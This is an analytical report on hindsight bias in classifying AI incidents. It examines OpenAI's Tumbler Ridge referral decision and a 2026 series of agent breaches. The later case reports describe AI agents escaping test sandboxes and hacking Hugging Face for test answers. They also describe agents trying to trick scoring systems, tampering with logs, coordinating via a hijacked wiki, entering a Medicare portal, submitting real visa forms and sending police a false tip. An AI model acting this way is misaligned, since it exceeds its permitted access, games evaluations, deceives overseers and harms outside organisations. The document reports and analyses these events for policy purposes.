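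| Remedy | Would require the operator, in foresight | Held the city liable, ordinary trial | Held the city liable, with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to consider alternatives (Kamin and Rachlinski) | 24% | 58% | 56% |
| Split trial (The Jury Expert) | 41% | 95% | 54% |

Splitting the trial clearly worked better than the instruction did, probably because people did not have to ignore information they had never received. Groebe concludes that it essentially eliminated hindsight bias, because the 54% did not differ significantly from the 41% in foresight. That conclusion is too strong, because a 13-point difference remains and a larger experiment might have found it significant.

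The method's effect depends on what damage jurors imagine. In a second experiment, all the mock jurors read a split trial. Some first read about a minor flood and described the most likely damage to the bakery, and 52% of them held the city liable. Others read about a devastating real flood and described the worst damage they could imagine, and 76% of them held the city liable. Hiding the severity of an AI incident from a reviewer may therefore help less if the reviewer can guess it, for instance from the urgency of the request.

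### Later repairs

Companies often fix a fault after an accident, and a jury may take the repair as proof that they should have fixed it sooner. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars the use of such repairs to prove negligence or a product defect. Courts may still admit them for other purposes, such as showing that a disputed precaution was feasible. The rule's main purpose is to avoid discouraging repairs, but it also removes one source of hindsight bias.

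Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos tested whether learning about safety measures taken after an accident affects judges' and jurors' decisions. At a 1992 conference, they gave Ohio judges a case about a man who said that a petrol can had exploded because it lacked a mesh screen. All the judges who knew only these facts and the manufacturer's defence ruled for the manufacturer. Among judges who also learned of a later warning and recall letter, and that another judge had excluded it from evidence, 75% ruled for the manufacturer. Guthrie reports that the corresponding figures for jurors were 91.2% and 72.7%.

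The federal product safety regulator had ordered the recall, so the letter was arguably some evidence of a real defect. But the law required the judges to disregard it, and a quarter of them ruled against the company, compared with none in the control group. The exclusion works well for a jury that never hears about the repair, but a judge has to read about the repair to exclude it, which makes the exclusion less effective.

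An official reviewing an AI incident could face the same difficulty. If, after the patient's death, the hospital changed its weight field to reject numbers without units, the original design might seem obviously dangerous. The official would need to know about the change when deciding whether the hospital was now safe, but not when estimating the danger on the Monday of the error.

### "Fraud by hindsight" and written standards

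Investors sometimes sue executives whose optimistic forecasts turned out to be wrong. American courts reject claims of "fraud by hindsight", in which the later failure is the only reason to think the forecast was dishonest. The investors have to identify facts that the executives knew or should have known when they made the forecast. Under a similar requirement for AI incidents, an authority could not fault a company for failing to report an early sign merely because a disaster followed.

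No published experiment appears to have tested whether this doctrine reduces bias. It should filter out cases that rest entirely on the outcome. But if investors produce an internal memo that mentioned a problem, a judge still has to decide how serious the memo would have seemed at the time. Knowing that the company later collapsed may make the memo look more important, just as knowing the ending made facts about the Gurka war look more important in Fischhoff's experiment.

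Courts can avoid some of these judgements by relying on standards that existed before the event. In malpractice cases, they often compare a doctor's conduct with the profession's customary practice. The business judgment rule similarly protects company directors who made an informed decision in good faith, even if it turned out badly. The court looks mainly at how they made the decision, and less at whether the risk was worth taking.

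A written standard gives little protection against hindsight bias if applying it requires estimating danger. The drawbridge jurors had an exact threshold of 10%, and hindsight still changed their verdicts. If the city's rule had been to post an operator whenever the river rose above 16 feet, jurors could have checked the river records. California's July 2025 clause on theft of model weights was closer to this kind of rule than the enacted clause is.

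Researchers have tested this approach only indirectly. The steady rulings on probable cause are consistent with it, but those experiments did not compare detailed standards with vague ones. A detailed standard can also be wrong or incomplete. For example, a rule that required a bridge operator only when the river reached a certain height would be inadequate if a barge could block the bridge at a lower level. A company that wrote its own standard would also have a reason to make it easy to meet.

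## Case report: the Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police. Sixteen days after the attack, the company told the Canadian government that under its current criteria it would refer the account to the police.

OpenAI made the original decision in June 2025, before any of the incident reporting laws described earlier applied to it. But its own rule for referring users to the police works like a risk-based trigger, because it depends on what a user might do. The case is also unusual because several people judged the account before anyone knew the outcome. Gomez and colleagues leave the case out of their stress test because AI did not cause the attack, but it still shows how a company's classification can change after a disaster.

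### From the flag to the letter

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged an account whose user had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages indicated possible real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

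The user opened a second account, which OpenAI did not detect. In February she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at the local secondary school, then herself. About 25 other people were injured. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) said OpenAI contacted them after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*. The public learned of the ban about ten days after the attack, when The Wall Street Journal reported the internal debate.

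Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February. Two days later O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI. She said that in June the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold, and that it would now refer the account.

### The old and new criteria

A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the June threshold required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary's word "planning" is narrower than "risk", since a person can pose a risk without typing out a plan. In August 2025, two months after the ban, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* told users that the company "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

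The revised criteria still require an imminent and credible risk but are more flexible about the evidence for it. O'Leary wrote that they now allow for users who do not discuss "the target, means, and timing" of planned violence. If a user writes for a week about wanting to shoot people but never mentions a place, a weapon or a date, a reviewer who expected those details might conclude there was no plan. Under the new criteria, a reviewer could refer the user based on the overall impression. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes the same approach but replaces "may refer" with a plain statement that the company notifies the police.

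The threshold may have changed a lot in practice, even though its main phrase, "imminent and credible", is nearly the same. The new version should catch more dangerous users, but deciding whether a conversation showed a "potential risk" takes more judgement than checking whether a user named a target. Reviewers will therefore probably disagree more often, and there is more room for hindsight when someone later reviews their decisions.

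O'Leary dates some of the changes only loosely:

| Change | Date OpenAI gives | Before or after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Work with outside experts to refine the criteria | "Several months" before 26 February 2026 | Before |
| Less emphasis on target, means and timing | None, but in place by 26 February | Probably before |
| Experts help assess difficult cases | None, but in place by 26 February | Probably before |
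| Direct contacts with Canadian police | Promised on 26 February | After |
| Better detection of banned users who return | Promised on 26 February | After |
| Regular review of the thresholds for automated flags | Promised on 26 February | After |

The second row matters most. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had changed its referral protocol "over the past several months", a period that mostly precedes the attack but includes the 16 days after it. The deaths were probably the reason if the company relaxed the criteria in mid-February, but they cannot have been if it did so in the autumn of 2025. A dated copy of the protocol would settle this.

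The people who applied the new criteria to the June account knew what its user had done, even on the earlier date. OpenAI attributes the changed classification to a deliberate change of threshold, one of the four explanations described at the start. A rule that counts only harm can't explain the change, because neither version of the criteria requires harm to have occurred. New facts are also a poor explanation, since O'Leary's statement concerns the account as the company found it in June. Biased judgement remains possible, because the new criteria still require someone to decide that the risk was imminent and credible, and that decision is easier to reach after a massacre.

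O'Leary does not mention whether OpenAI reviewed other accounts it had declined to refer. If it had done so before the attack, its staff could have judged the June account under the new criteria without knowing the outcome.

### What people knew in June 2025

OpenAI had the messages, the automated flag and the opinions of the employees who read them. According to one of the lawsuits, the system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). That phrase may only be the name of a category that the software uses for many kinds of message, rather than a finding that the user was planning an attack. OpenAI sends flagged accounts to human reviewers because its software can misread intent.

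Other signs emerged in the days after the attack. The user had made a Roblox game that simulated a mass shooting at a mall and had posted about guns on Reddit, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026). She had also posted pictures of herself at a gun range. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that OpenAI's reviewers had seen any of this in June.

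Local police had information that OpenAI lacked, because they had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. The press reports do not date these visits, so some may have come after June 2025. Still, a referral might have been more useful to officers who already knew the family than someone reading only the messages would expect. This is an argument for referring doubtful cases, since a company often can't tell what the police already know.

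The second account was also discovered later. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI found it only after the police released the attacker's name. Looser referral criteria could not have helped, because nobody at the company was reviewing that account. The promised improvements in detection address this separate failure.

The messages were still secret in September. In early December a federal judge refused to keep them entirely sealed and allowed only narrow redactions, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had refused the user's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those totals are weak evidence of what reviewers saw in June, because they apparently include the months after the ban: the company also discussed the user's reaction to updates from the autumn of 2025. OpenAI has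 not published its internal protocol, the reviewers' written assessments or the number of similar accounts it considered that year.

### Was the warning clear enough at the time?

The best evidence that the messages seemed alarming at the time is that some employees wanted to call the police. They recommended this in June, without knowing that anyone would die, so hindsight cannot have influenced them. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has cited the internal review itself as a sign of how alarming the messages were. That is weaker evidence, because a human review normally follows a flag, although a debate among a dozen people is presumably less routine.

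What those employees believed is less certain. The Wall Street Journal describes them as seeing an indication of potential real-world violence. The Next Web (2026) quotes a stronger phrase, "an imminent risk of serious harm to others". If they thought the risk was imminent, they were arguing that the account met the existing threshold, but if they thought violence was merely possible, they may have accepted that it fell short and wanted to report it anyway. The lawsuits take the stronger view and allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people.

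The accounts of the debate also date from after the attack. OpenAI confirms that it considered a referral, so the debate took place, but people who took part may now remember their doubts as firmer than they were. Fischhoff and Beyth's students misremembered their forecasts about President Nixon's trips in the same way. Messages the employees wrote in June 2025 would be much better evidence, and some may become public through the lawsuits.

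On the other reading, the account stands out only because of what its user later did. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and many of them describe violence in fiction, in anger or out of curiosity about the news. The leaders who decided against a referral did not know the outcome either, and they reached the opposite conclusion from some of their staff.

The eight months between the ban and the attack also support the leaders' decision, at least under the rule they were applying. If "imminent" means within days or weeks, the attack does not show that violence was imminent in June. The user may have had no plan then and formed one over the winter. The rule itself may still be too narrow, since the police would surely want to know about a person who is likely to kill someone within a year.

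Some employees recognised the danger without hindsight, but informed people disagreed about the same messages, which suggests that the account was close to the threshold. Knowledge of the outcome changes the most verdicts in borderline cases, so a reader who now finds the decision obviously wrong is probably more confident than the evidence available in June would justify.

A fairer test would mix the June messages with messages from other flagged accounts and ask threat assessors which users they would refer. Norwegian radiologists re-read old mammograms in this way and classified far fewer cancers as missed. But the publicity will make it hard to find assessors who do not recognise the case.

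British Columbia claims in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". That is possible, but the police had already visited the home and removed guns from it, and eight people still died. If the messages mentioned no target or date, nobody knows what officers would have done with a report about them. People who know about the deaths may find it easy to imagine the call working because they know what it needed to stop.

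### An illustration with 10,000 accounts

The accounts that came to nothing are missing from the public discussion of this case. Invented numbers show why they matter. Suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts for violent content in a year, and two of the users later turn violent. The company could adopt either of two rules:

| | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts referred to police | 20 | 2,000 |
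| Violent users referred | 1 | 2 |
| Violent users missed | 1 | 0 |
| Other users referred | 19 | 1,998 |
| Referrals that are right | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 |

The lenient rule refers every flagged user who turns violent, but 999 of every 1,000 users it refers are harmless. This is because violence is very rare among flagged users, not because reviewers are careless. Even when a rule clears 80% of the harmless users, the rest still far outnumber the violent ones.

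After an attack, the public sees the one account that the strict rule missed, but not the other 1,979 that the lenient rule would have added, many of which may have looked much the same. If they did, then on the evidence available at the time, the chance that this user would turn violent was about 1 in 2,000. A critic who says the danger was obvious therefore has to explain how a reviewer could have told this account from the rest.

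Perhaps a reviewer could have recognized the Tumbler Ridge account as unusually worrying. It belonged to a small and worrying group if a dozen employees debate only 20 accounts a year, but not if they debate thousands. In the first case, 1 in 20 may be the more accurate estimate. Knowing how many such debates OpenAI has would be more informative than any further detail about the attack.

The main limit of a single case is that it cannot show how often accounts like this one precede violence, and it gives little reason to change the estimate. With the tally used for the hospital, one more violent user among 10,000 flagged accounts would raise the estimated rate from 0.02% to 0.03%. The case also cannot show that the new criteria are better than the old ones, because that depends partly on how many harmless users OpenAI would report to the police under them. Nor is it a measure of hindsight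 bias at OpenAI, since the company changed its criteria between the two judgements, and different people may have made those judgements.

### Privacy and missed cases

An unnecessary referral can do harm. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that police involvement can cause users and their families. Al-Sibai reported for Futurism that many users were furious when the company disclosed in August 2025 that it scanned conversations and might pass some to the police. OpenAI cited privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases at the time. People who fear a police visit may also stop confiding in a chatbot that would have urged them to get help.

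Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, also objected on principle, questioning how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state" in an interview for BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. OpenAI faces lawsuits for reporting too little. In September 2026 two ChatGPT users also filed a proposed class action against it over the human review of private conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

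One could reply that a missed case is far worse than an unnecessary referral. In the illustration, moving from the strict rule to the lenient one adds 1,980 referrals and catches one more violent user. If the police could stop one such user in four, preventing one attack would take about 7,900 extra referrals. If that attack would have killed eight people, that is about 1,000 referrals per life saved. Many people would accept 1,000 awkward conversations with police to save a life, but they might not accept 1,000 armed raids. The police also have limited time, and many weak referrals could delay their response to a strong one.

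A case in Brazil shows how serious a referral can be for the user. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 36-year-old farmer accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to the Brazilian government. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only his side of the conversation.

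OpenAI cites the arrest as evidence that its referrals disrupt violent plots, and the arrest may have saved the boy's life. But if the police step in before an attack, nobody learns whether there would have been one, so a referral that prevented a killing can look the same afterwards as one that led to a man being jailed only for his words. A missed attack is impossible to overlook, so a company that learns mainly from its visible mistakes will tend to keep loosening its referral criteria, whether or not the extra referrals do more good than harm.

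### Lawsuits, policy and referral figures

In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026). People often regret a decision because of its result, so the apology does not settle whether the June decision was wrong given what OpenAI knew at the time.

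Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman that month, and 30 more people who were present at the shooting sued on 2 September. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, blamed the new suits on OpenAI for leaving mediation. The September complaints allege that the team responsible for public relations overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that public relations considerations played no part in the decision and that the executive named in the complaints was not involved in it.

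*OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the province filed its own suit in California on 21 September. No court has yet tested the allegations. OpenAI first argued that the victims' cases belonged in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. On 7 December it asked the federal courts to dismiss the suits, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn the police. It said its position differed from that of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens "a readily identifiable person". If the cases reach a jury, the jurors will know about the deaths, as did the residents who judged therapists more harshly in Labine and Labine's experiment.

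Canadian ministers threatened legislation in February unless OpenAI changed its practices, and the federal government reconvened an expert panel on online harms, according to The Logic. Eby called OpenAI's promises "cold comfort" and asked for a national standard with a minimum reporting threshold, Global News reported. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) also discusses a legal framework for reporting serious online threats. A statutory threshold would stop each company from setting its own, but legislators would face the same choice between a strict rule and a lenient one, and they would make it with one terrible case in mind.

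OpenAI disclosed on 30 October that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day. Rijo notes that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and did not say how many accounts it had reviewed or how many referrals led to charges. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the revised criteria increased the number of referrals, or how often the referrals are right. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. The first will cover July to December 2026, so unless the company adds older figures, it will contain no data from before the criteria changed.

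## Case report: breaches by AI agents under test in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal test of hacking ability broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test, and nobody had told them to attack another company. Nobody was injured and the known financial harm was limited. The Tumbler Ridge case had an ambiguous warning and a terrible outcome, whereas this breach shows how authorities classify an event that was alarming in itself but did little harm.

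### California: below the threshold

California's was the only one of the three American incident laws in force that summer. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said at a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later said that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

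Three of the law's four categories require harm that had not occurred, which leaves the clause on deception. In July Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had checked the breach against each part of that clause:

- **Deception of the developer:** uncertain. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but they may simply have used every available means, and nobody outside knew whether they had tried to hide it.
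- **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour:** arguably met. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, and did not plan for an attack on a real company.
- **Materially increased catastrophic risk:** the hardest to satisfy, because a breach with limited costs and no injuries is a long way from mass casualties.

Press accounts sometimes make the exception for evaluations sound broader than it is. For example, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. On that reading, a developer could ignore almost anything a model did during a test.

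The case for deception became stronger after the hearing. On 26 August outside investigators reported that the agents had worked for days on ways to trick the test's scoring system and tried to tamper with logs. Falsifying a log is much closer to deception than using a forbidden route. The report added new facts about the event, so it could justify a different classification without hindsight bias. But the spokesperson's statement, which Mission Local published in September, gave no sign that the office had reconsidered.

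Whether the requirement of increased risk was met would still be in dispute, because the small amount of damage is weak evidence about what similar agents might do with a different goal. Snow's reported remarks include no estimate of that risk, so there is no way to tell whether the outcome influenced his office's view.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has separately announced an investigation into the hack. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53.

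### The EU: reported, but perhaps not reportable

OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office. Anthropic had found a similar case, and both companies had informed EU officials by early August, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026).

Whether OpenAI had to file a report is disputed. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, point out that the breach arguably led to none of the four harmful results in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains that the duty to report also begins only when a company places a model on the market. OpenAI says it never intended to release the model that did most of the hacking.

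That last argument is weaker than it looks, because some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model. Those agents executed code on a Hugging Face server and read protected data. OpenAI has also signed the EU's Code of Practice, so even if the Act's definition did not cover the hack, OpenAI may have had to report it as a serious cybersecurity breach.

The AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Office documents voluntarily, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, confirmed on 14 October that the Office had sent such requests, but did not name the companies.

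Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this step as an investigation, and other outlets followed. But the Commission's spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Formal proceedings could open in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

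Lawyers doubt that the Act covers the two companies' breaches, because it exempts research and the breaches happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the events could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A case on that basis would depend on what OpenAI should have foreseen, and the officials deciding it would already know about the breach.

### What OpenAI noticed beforehand

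OpenAI published a technical report on the breach on 26 August. It describes several occasions when staff saw their agents misbehaving before Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been hacked. The dates below come from OpenAI's report.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team observed it; OpenAI describes no further response |
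| 27 June | Agents in a hacking test probing the internal network and exchanging messages | On-call staff investigated and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Signs that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal server | Staff opened a security incident, took the server offline and made repairs; tests resumed on 7 July |

The break-in at Hugging Face happened between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the hack had affected its data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover the next day that its own agents were responsible, and it told the public on 21 July. The events of May became public only in August, when OpenAI staff described them at the Black Hat security conference, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

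Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* went further, stating that OpenAI knew in late May that models were reaching the open internet. One team did know, but OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the message board and of what the agents' communication meant. The responders of 27 June had known about the board, but that information had not reached those leaders.

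OpenAI concluded that "with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. But staff classed one of these signals, the compromised server, as a security incident six days before the first break-in at Hugging Face, so they did not need hindsight to see it as a problem. They seem to have treated it mainly as a fault in the server's software, which they reported to the software's maker, and less as a sign of what the agents would do next.

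The decision of 27 June is harder to assess. Some hacking is expected during a test of hacking ability, so an alert that would be shocking elsewhere may look routine. But the responders had already seen agents coordinating with each other and using an internal service to move around the network. Knowing how many similar alerts there were that year, and how many came to nothing, would help establish how unusual this one looked.

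OpenAI suggests that part of the problem was a missing category, since agents' behaviour does not always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories". The responders had a category for a compromised server but may not have had one for a group of agents working together to get past their controls.

OpenAI also states that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. But it expanded this system after the breach, and a detector improved with a particular failure in mind will usually catch that failure. A fairer measure would include the system's false alarms, which could be numerous across billions of runs.

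### What the outside investigators left out

Little independent evidence exists about these decisions. OpenAI allowed three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, to work at its offices for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers 26 June to 13 July, so it does not cover the observations of late May.

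The decisions of 27 June and 5 July fall within those dates, but the investigators had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI acted appropriately on what it knew. According to Mission Local, they also agreed not to assess how effective its safeguards were, how far its security had failed, or how well it investigated and repaired the problem. Their work is good evidence of what the agents did, but outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of how its staff responded, although the company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its key findings.

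Deciding when an incident began is also a matter of classification. In a shorter post about the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) describes 7 to 13 July as the period OpenAI "defined as in-scope for this incident". OpenAI's report similarly places the message board, the alert of 27 June and the compromised server under activity "prior to" the incident. This division has a technical basis, since the agents relied on a different flaw after 8 July. But if the incident is dated from May instead, the several weeks before July are part of it rather than a warning period, and it was already under way when staff first noticed it. That makes the decision to keep testing look considerably worse.

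### Other cases that came to light

After the breach, companies disclosed a series of other cases, most of which had happened earlier or at about the same time. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September, notes that the public learned of the recent cases through independent researchers, AI firms, hacked companies and government evaluators. The table shows four cases with reasonably clear dates.

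| Case | When it happened | When the company noticed | When it told those affected or the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: German wiki | Spring 2026 | Weeks before going public | 5 September |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Anthropic: false police tip | July | Late September | Early October |
| Anthropic: visa forms | May and August | By early October | By early October |

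The Medicare case has the best records, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of messages about it. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a government portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the case by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of runs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI began that review because of Hugging Face. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

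OpenAI told the Australian government about the break-in 84 days after it happened. At least 29 of those days came after the company had documented the case, so better monitoring could not have shortened that part. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

OpenAI also described the event mildly. It emailed a public inbox for security tips about a "security vulnerability", and the agency's staff began by checking whether the vulnerability was real. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. The office might have heard sooner if the email had begun by saying that an AI agent had broken into a government server.

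In the German case, OpenAI agents took over a disused wiki and used it to pass messages to one another, writing roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September as a case of misalignment, meaning the agents had acted against their developer's intentions. Reuters had found that the company's leaders knew weeks earlier. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report (The Brussels Times, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026), but would not give the report's date. The Next Web notes that nothing was stolen and nobody has shown any measurable harm, so it is unclear which deadline applied.

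Anthropic's visa case began when a practice copy of an American government form failed to load, and a model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that this happened once in May and 19 times in August, and that the department had processed none of the applications when Anthropic discovered them. The first application was trivial on its own, but if someone had noticed it in May and treated it as a near miss, Anthropic might have prevented the other 19.

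Another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the police criticised the company for taking about two months to find and report the false tip.

The timing of the remaining cases is less clear. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* covers the breach that Anthropic reported to the EU. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only because The Wall Street Journal asked. Mission Local reports that Meta's systems have also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, but gives no dates.

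### Hindsight bias, better searching or a new standard?

Hindsight bias can explain a changed classification only if someone earlier judged much the same facts to be less serious. In the Medicare case, nobody at OpenAI appears to have judged the facts before August, because nobody had found them. The same is probably true of the false police tip. Better searching turned up these cases. The dates support this, since the companies found in August and September what their agents had done in the preceding months.

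OpenAI reviewed its old runs after its agents had hacked another company, and it might not have done so if the hack had failed. Reviews prompted by harm usually overlook harmless events, but this one also found cases that had done little damage. A monthly count of disclosures would therefore show a surge in the autumn even if agents had misbehaved just as often in the spring.

Searching does not explain the wiki or the Gemini case. OpenAI's leaders and Google seem to have known about these events before they said anything, and they spoke only after outsiders had started asking. The companies may have regarded the events as serious all along, or may never have formally classified them, so the date of an announcement does not reliably show when a company changed its mind.

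The decision of 27 June is the one most likely to have been judged with hindsight bias. Staff thought the test could continue, but two months later OpenAI said that signals of this kind could have prompted earlier action. New facts partly explain the change. The later investigation established that agents had already taken administrator-level control of the server on 26 June, the day before the alert. Knowing this would have given staff good reason to stop the test, whatever happened afterwards. OpenAI does not report that they knew, so the finding does not show that they were careless.

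OpenAI has also adopted a new standard: if its monitors raise a severe alert and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Staff would now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they left it running because they saw no need to stop it. The company is also writing severity levels for attempts to get around controls and for unauthorised coordination between agents, which will apply even if no harm results. An alert like the one in June would probably stop a test today because OpenAI has deliberately changed its threshold.

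On 20 July, a day before it accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI announced that it had paused a different unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to KQED. This is some evidence that OpenAI already considered harmless escapes worth disclosing. But Hugging Face had announced its hack four days earlier, and OpenAI found its own connection to that hack on the same day, so OpenAI's announcement cannot show what its standard was before the breach.

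### Would SB 1047 have covered the breach?

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the breach because it gave several ways for an incident to become reportable. His claim can be checked against the bill's 2024 text, unlike most claims about what would have happened.

Two of the bill's routes fit the breaches well, because the agents acted autonomously in ways no user had requested and the controls that should have contained them failed. Neither route required deception, so OpenAI could not have relied on doubts about whether its agents had deceived anyone. But the bill also required a demonstrable increase in the risk of critical harm, a requirement that resembles the part of SB 53 that Arnold and Llerena consider hardest to meet.

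OpenAI could have argued that stealing the answers to a test is far removed from mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and that the breach revealed an existing risk without increasing it. But in its own report, OpenAI called the agents' abilities "a critical shift in the security landscape" and warned that attackers will copy such methods. It would have been awkward for the company to then deny that the breach demonstrated any greater risk. The models would also have had to exceed the bill's limits of size and cost.

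Wiener is probably right that OpenAI would have had to report the breach. It is much less likely that the bill would have produced a warning beforehand. Staff who did not think the test needed to stop on 27 June would hardly have concluded that it had raised the risk of mass casualties. If the duty had begun when OpenAI recognised its agents' role on 20 July, the state would have received a report at about the time of the public announcement. The bill would then only have made disclosure a legal requirement instead of a voluntary act.

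The July 2025 version of SB 53 might have fitted the case better. Its deception clause required no finding about risk, so the attempt to falsify logs could have been enough to meet it.

Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI makes a different argument for SB 1047, that its mandatory audits could have helped prevent the breach. This is possible but cannot be tested by reading the definition of an incident. Wiener, who was running for Congress, told Mission Local that critics had called the risks science fiction and that "it turns out we were right". Agents did escape and attack a company, as the bill's supporters had feared, but the breach is weaker evidence about the mass casualties that the bill was chiefly meant to prevent.

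The critics of SB 1047 have mostly kept their positions. Governor Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats", and two members of Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret opposing SB 1047. OpenAI, whose leaders also opposed SB 1047, has since called for strengthening SB 53.

### The federal response

After Anthropic reported that its models had used government websites, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, named after the administration's term for AI, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported this on 9 October in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force asked Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, to design a process for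 such reports.

The demand may have little legal force, despite the word "must". Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that no federal law clearly requires companies to report that an agent has broken out. Companies that want government contracts or goodwill still have good reason to comply.

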